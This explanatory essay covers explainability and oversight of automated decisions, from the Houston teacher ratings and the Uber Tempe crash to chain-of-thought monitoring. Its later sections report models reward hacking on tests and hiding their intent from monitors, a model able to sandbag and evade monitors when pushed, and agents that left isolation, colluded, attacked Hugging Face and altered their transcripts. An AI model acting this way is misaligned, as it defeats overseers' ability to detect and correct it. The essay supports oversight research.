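The Houston school district used ratings from a private company to decide which teachers to dismiss. The ratings estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The company kept its method secret, and the teachers' own expert couldn't reproduce the ratings. In 2017 a federal judge allowed part of the teachers' case to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their ratings were correct. He didn't find that the ratings were wrong, and he saw no need to make the company reveal its method, since a court could instead stop the district from dismissing people on the basis of a secret calculation. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings that remained unverified.

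This is the clearest example of an institution that had to change its conduct because it couldn't explain a decision. Ratings that were accurate on average would not have helped the district, because the teachers' complaint was about procedure. A simple description of the main factors might not have satisfied the teachers either, since they needed enough data and detail to recalculate the rating.

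The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters. Many had to repay a whole year's benefit or more over small paperwork errors. The authority used a risk model to choose which claims to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that the officials who reviewed high-risk claims weren't told why the model had selected them. Persistent parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority for discriminatory use of nationality data.

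A list of the model's inputs would have revealed the use of nationality much sooner, but not the harsh repayment rule, which did much of the damage and had nothing to do with the model. To reveal that rule, someone had to make the government justify its policy.

Amsterdam tried to avoid a similar scandal. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city built a readable model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It was an additive model, like the one in the pneumonia study, with 15 inputs. In early tests, it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, it was reportedly biased instead against Dutch nationals and women. The model also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

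The developers could read the model, but they learned how it would treat new applicants only by trying it. The city stopped it without a lawsuit or a scandal because it had decided in advance to test the system and was willing to act on the results. A council representing welfare recipients had objected from the start that the city shouldn't treat applicants as suspects, an objection that even a readable and unbiased model wouldn't have answered.

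### What the public prefers

People generally want explanations from AI but will often give them up for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Participants thought understanding a system mattered more when the stakes were high or when it allocated something scarce. But when they had to choose between understanding and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

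Members of two citizens' juries in England valued explanations more in some settings than in others. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports that each jury's 18 members spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but considered explanations at least as important as accuracy for screening job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

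The difference makes sense, because a patient and a hospital both want the right diagnosis, while a job applicant may suspect that the employer wants something else. The difference also suggests that an argument from medicine, such as London's, won't persuade people about loans. Thirty-six jurors can't represent a country, but they had far more time to think than people who answer a survey.

Both studies asked people to assume a conflict between accuracy and explanation. That conflict is usually small for loan applications, so a bank can't cite these results as public consent to a black-box model. The results also don't show whether people would accept published error rates for each group in place of an explanation of their own case.

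### Why a human reviewer may not be enough

Governments often try to reassure people by promising that a person will review the machine's decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, as the experiments on overreliance also suggest. Second, the policies therefore make faulty systems seem acceptable, and when something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision instead of the officials who chose the system.

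The Dutch officials, for example, were formally responsible for reviewing the claims the model selected, but they didn't know why it had selected them. An explanation might have helped, but it wouldn't have given them the power to change the model or the repayment rule.

Green wants agencies to justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This puts the burden on the people who can still choose a different system. But the process would be slow, and an agency that wanted the system could produce a favourable study, so the reviewers would need to be independent enough to reject the plan.

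Some financial regulators came to doubt human review in 2026 for a different reason, the speed and number of decisions. The FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in real time as the use of agents grows. It notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps per task and completes 100 tasks a day, checking each step for ten seconds would take about 83 hours, more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts.

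Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also said in a speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that relying on a person to approve everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that finance may need more sophisticated arrangements for accountability. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider it more important to retain overall accountability.

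Firms have similar doubts. The Bank of England runs an AI consortium with members from banks, technology companies and universities, whose views are not official policy. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that in February members debated whether human review was sufficient, and one warned that errors could become hard to detect as firms used more AI. According to the June minutes, members observed that firms rely widely on human review even though it isn't practical everywhere, and suggested making more use of exercises that simulate failures.

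The FSB still lists closer human scrutiny among the controls a bank can use when it can't explain a model well. This is reasonable if the reviewer has other evidence, such as documents the network didn't see. A reviewer with only the application and the score may repeat the network's mistake.

According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also still asks for human oversight, along with senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. Personal responsibility deals with Green's worry about blame, because the blame falls on someone with the power to withdraw the system. But to know when to withdraw a lending network, that manager would still need refusal rates by group, records of each version and a way to investigate individual complaints.

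## What does oversight of autonomous systems need from explanation?

A bank can require a loan officer to read every refusal before it goes out, but nobody can approve each steering correction of a self-driving car, and financial regulators now doubt that anyone can approve each step a software agent takes. When people can't approve each action, they have to oversee the system before they let it operate, while it runs, and after something goes wrong.

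Before a system is used, tests measure how often it fails in the situations the testers thought of, and an account of its design can reveal situations it can't handle at all. While the system runs, a log of its actions can trigger an alarm, but an explanation helps only if someone can read it in time to intervene. After an accident, investigators use logs to establish what happened, and then need an explanation of the causes to know what to change.

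### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from data the car recorded. The table shows how the car's software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

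| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
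| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time and tracked her until the impact. The fault was in how the software used its classifications. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, so it expected a vehicle to follow its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore kept treating the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no history. The software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

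Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. From a speed of *v* metres per second, the car could therefore stop in about

1.4*v* − 2.3 + (*v* − 4.9)² / 14 metres.

At 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, that is 42 metres. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and still about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds. A correct prediction at either moment would have let it stop within Uber's limits. When the software finally predicted a collision, at 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained.

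Uber had also limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, and it defined an emergency as any situation that required more than these limits allowed. Because the company worried about false alarms, in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it didn't alert the operator. After that second, it could no longer prevent the crash within the limits, so it planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the woman. Tempe's police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, roughly the distance left when the one-second pause began, although real brakes take a moment to reach full force.

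### Causes in design and supervision

The investigators could establish all this from the log and the rules for predicting paths and braking, without knowing why the classifier had taken the woman for a vehicle. A feature attribution for that decision might have highlighted the bicycle's wheels, but it would have left out the rule that discarded her earlier positions. After the crash, Uber changed the software in two ways that make a wrong classification less dangerous, whatever caused it. The updated software keeps an object's history when the object's class changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision.

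The investigators could do this because Uber's engineers had divided the driving into separate steps and logged the result of each. A single deep network that turned camera images directly into steering and braking would leave no list of object classes and predicted paths, so its developers would need another way to record what it had detected.

Uber's test cars had travelled the same route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A regulator looking only at these outcomes would have had little reason to suspect a problem with pedestrians. Someone who read the prediction rules could have asked how the car would respond to a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and tested it with a dummy.

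Supervision also failed. The operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her eyes were off the road from six seconds until about one second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But a camera recorded her putting a phone in the console, and the tablet's log showed no input from her during the last 19 minutes. Norvig's warning about explanations people give afterwards applies here, but investigators could check her account against the footage and the log.

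The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, without fully replacing it. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, but the results still suggest that a second, simpler safeguard could have saved her.

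The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame. American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a court has to establish the facts separately to hold a company to account.

### Standards and reporting rules for vehicles

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5. It sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 3 requires a function that explains the system's latest action on request, and level 4 requires one that answers questions about what the system would do in a given situation. The separate grades are useful because a system can serve one group well and another badly. In Tempe, the investigators had a record of every change in classification,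 while the operator got one alert, too late to act. A high grade shows only that people can get information about a system, not that the system is safe.

American regulators concentrate on reporting. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, within days if the crash is serious. These reports provide data for outcome testing and help the agency decide which crashes to investigate. In January 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of a collision in Santa Monica, California, between a Waymo car and a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB began its own investigation. Waymo classes the car's system as Level 4, meaning it doesn't rely on a driver to take over, so the investigators have more reason than in Tempe to look for causes in the design. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act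 2024 also provides for inspectors who look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

### Why reasoning text can serve as evidence

A software agent's command log corresponds to the car's record of speed and braking. Many agents also leave a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. An investigator might use it to learn why an agent deleted a file, which the command alone doesn't show.

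A model's chain of thought can be good evidence of how it reached its answer because the model may need to write it to do the task. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before writing each word. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them as input. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that models need this text to do sufficiently difficult tasks.

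On easier tasks, a model can compute its answer internally and then write a justification that has little to do with that computation. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. This reasoning is unfaithful in the same way that post-hoc explanations can be, even though the model writes it before giving the answer.

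Reasoning text can be useful for oversight without being completely faithful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If the text omits half of the calculation but mentions a plan to cheat, a monitor can still use it to catch the cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. A monitoring model that saw only its actions caught 60% of these cheats, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

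*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. Its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Hendrycks and Nanda, who disagree about mechanistic interpretability. Developers could lose this opportunity by changing what they reward in training, or by adopting designs in which models reason more in internal values and less in words.

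### How punishing bad reasoning can hide it

When a model writes that it plans to cheat, developers may want to penalise that text during training. Suppose an agent earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. The program passes 40% of the time if the agent works honestly and 90% of the time if it cheats. The developers add a monitor that deducts 1 point whenever it detects cheating. The monitor detects 80% of the cheating that the agent mentions in its reasoning text and 10% of the cheating that it leaves out.

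| Behaviour | Average reward without penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheat and mention it | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cheat without mentioning it | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Training favours cheating whether or not developers penalise reasoning text that reveals it. Developers can often see the cheating without the penalty, but the penalty steers training towards a form that the monitor usually misses. In experiments by Baker and colleagues, a little pressure on the reasoning text improved behaviour, but under too much, the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention.

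The developers could instead leave the monitor out of the reward and use it to find the faulty tests. If they repair the tests so that cheating gets no reward, honest work becomes the best strategy and the model's written reasoning stays informative. But repairs take time, and a developer who can't find every fault may have to accept a model that misbehaves more, or learns more slowly, to keep its reasoning readable. Baker and colleagues call this a "monitorability tax". Explainability and alignment conflict directly inside the model here, because the training that would suppress the bad behaviour fastest can also destroy the best evidence of it.

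In September 2026, OpenAI recommended hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that graders saw the reasoning in some training of its recent models, though its own analysis did not find that this made the models harder to monitor.

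### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

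These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that it does so in normal use. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if those flags depend on the reasoning text, part of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of the cases, giving 80 flags. Forty flags for Astra could then mean 50 cases at the same detection rate, or 100 cases at half the rate. To tell which, OpenAI would need to plant known misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitor catches in each model.

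Reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer added to the concern. This design passes a model's internal values through the same layers several times, which allows more computation between words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than that other companies would take the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

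OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed something similar. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want shared limits on capability, and the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the models. This would make a form of explainability a condition for building more capable systems. Their proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits.

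### Approval before use and monitoring during it

OpenAI wants to base approval on safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those already used in aviation or nuclear power.

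The guidelines include a check on one-sided arguments. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team must write a dissenting report looking for weaknesses in the case. Senior leaders then review both, and any of them can veto the run. Because all these people work for OpenAI, the check depends on how far the company lets them delay its own models. Under the guidelines, auditors should also have enough access to verify the case.

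A safety case could use a model's written reasoning as evidence, but only if tests support it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets two main conditions: the model's reasoning must remain monitorable, and the model must be unable to cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. To check the second condition, evaluators have to measure which dangerous tasks the model can do without a chain of thought.

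Testing a system before use will miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

A monitor also has to avoid raising more alerts than people can handle. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise almost 1,100 alerts, of which only 95 would be real. Reasoning text can help people sort these alerts, because it may show at once that a suspicious command was part of the assigned task. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*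 reports that OpenAI uses several layers of checks. The first looks for patterns in a model's internal values, the next uses other models to review its reasoning and actions, and a further layer examines the full record to determine whether a person needs to intervene. The first layer doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it might still work if the reasoning text becomes less informative.

OpenAI tested this system on recorded activity from an attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the monitoring. A new incident in September was a better test. When a model reached the internet during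 training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### What investigators learned from the agents' records

The attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, during an evaluation of the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation communicated with each other, and about 700 joined the attack.

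A log of commands could have established that the attack happened, but the reasons would have been harder to infer. From the agents' messages and reasoning, METR concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Someone who saw only the commands might easily have guessed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. The text also showed agents joining in after recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Without that evidence, a developer might have rewritten the instructions, thinking the agents had misunderstood them.

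Some of the causes lay in how people had set up the evaluation. Unintended faults in the test had left many of the agents involved with tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and the separation between agents had failed. As in Tempe, investigators could identify these causes without tracing the computations inside a network.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents had looked for ways to alter them, and METR found false entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of those it evaluated. An investigator needs at least one record that the system under investigation can't change. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's separate control modules and found them consistent. OpenAI's guidelines now recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. Storing them this way protects the record but doesn't make the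 reasoning in it faithful.

The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, although METR states that, except where noted, the omissions didn't affect its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

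A full investigation would also have to explain how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. Reading the agent's transcripts can suggest an answer, but testing it takes experiments that measure outcomes. OpenAI's guidelines mention two kinds. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears. In resampling, they restart an agent from a recorded point many times and count how often it does the same thing.

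METR estimates that such an investigation could take weeks or months. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate a crash that lasted a few seconds, and it had a mandate from Congress, whereas METR worked at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing other incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists them as six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. More complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.
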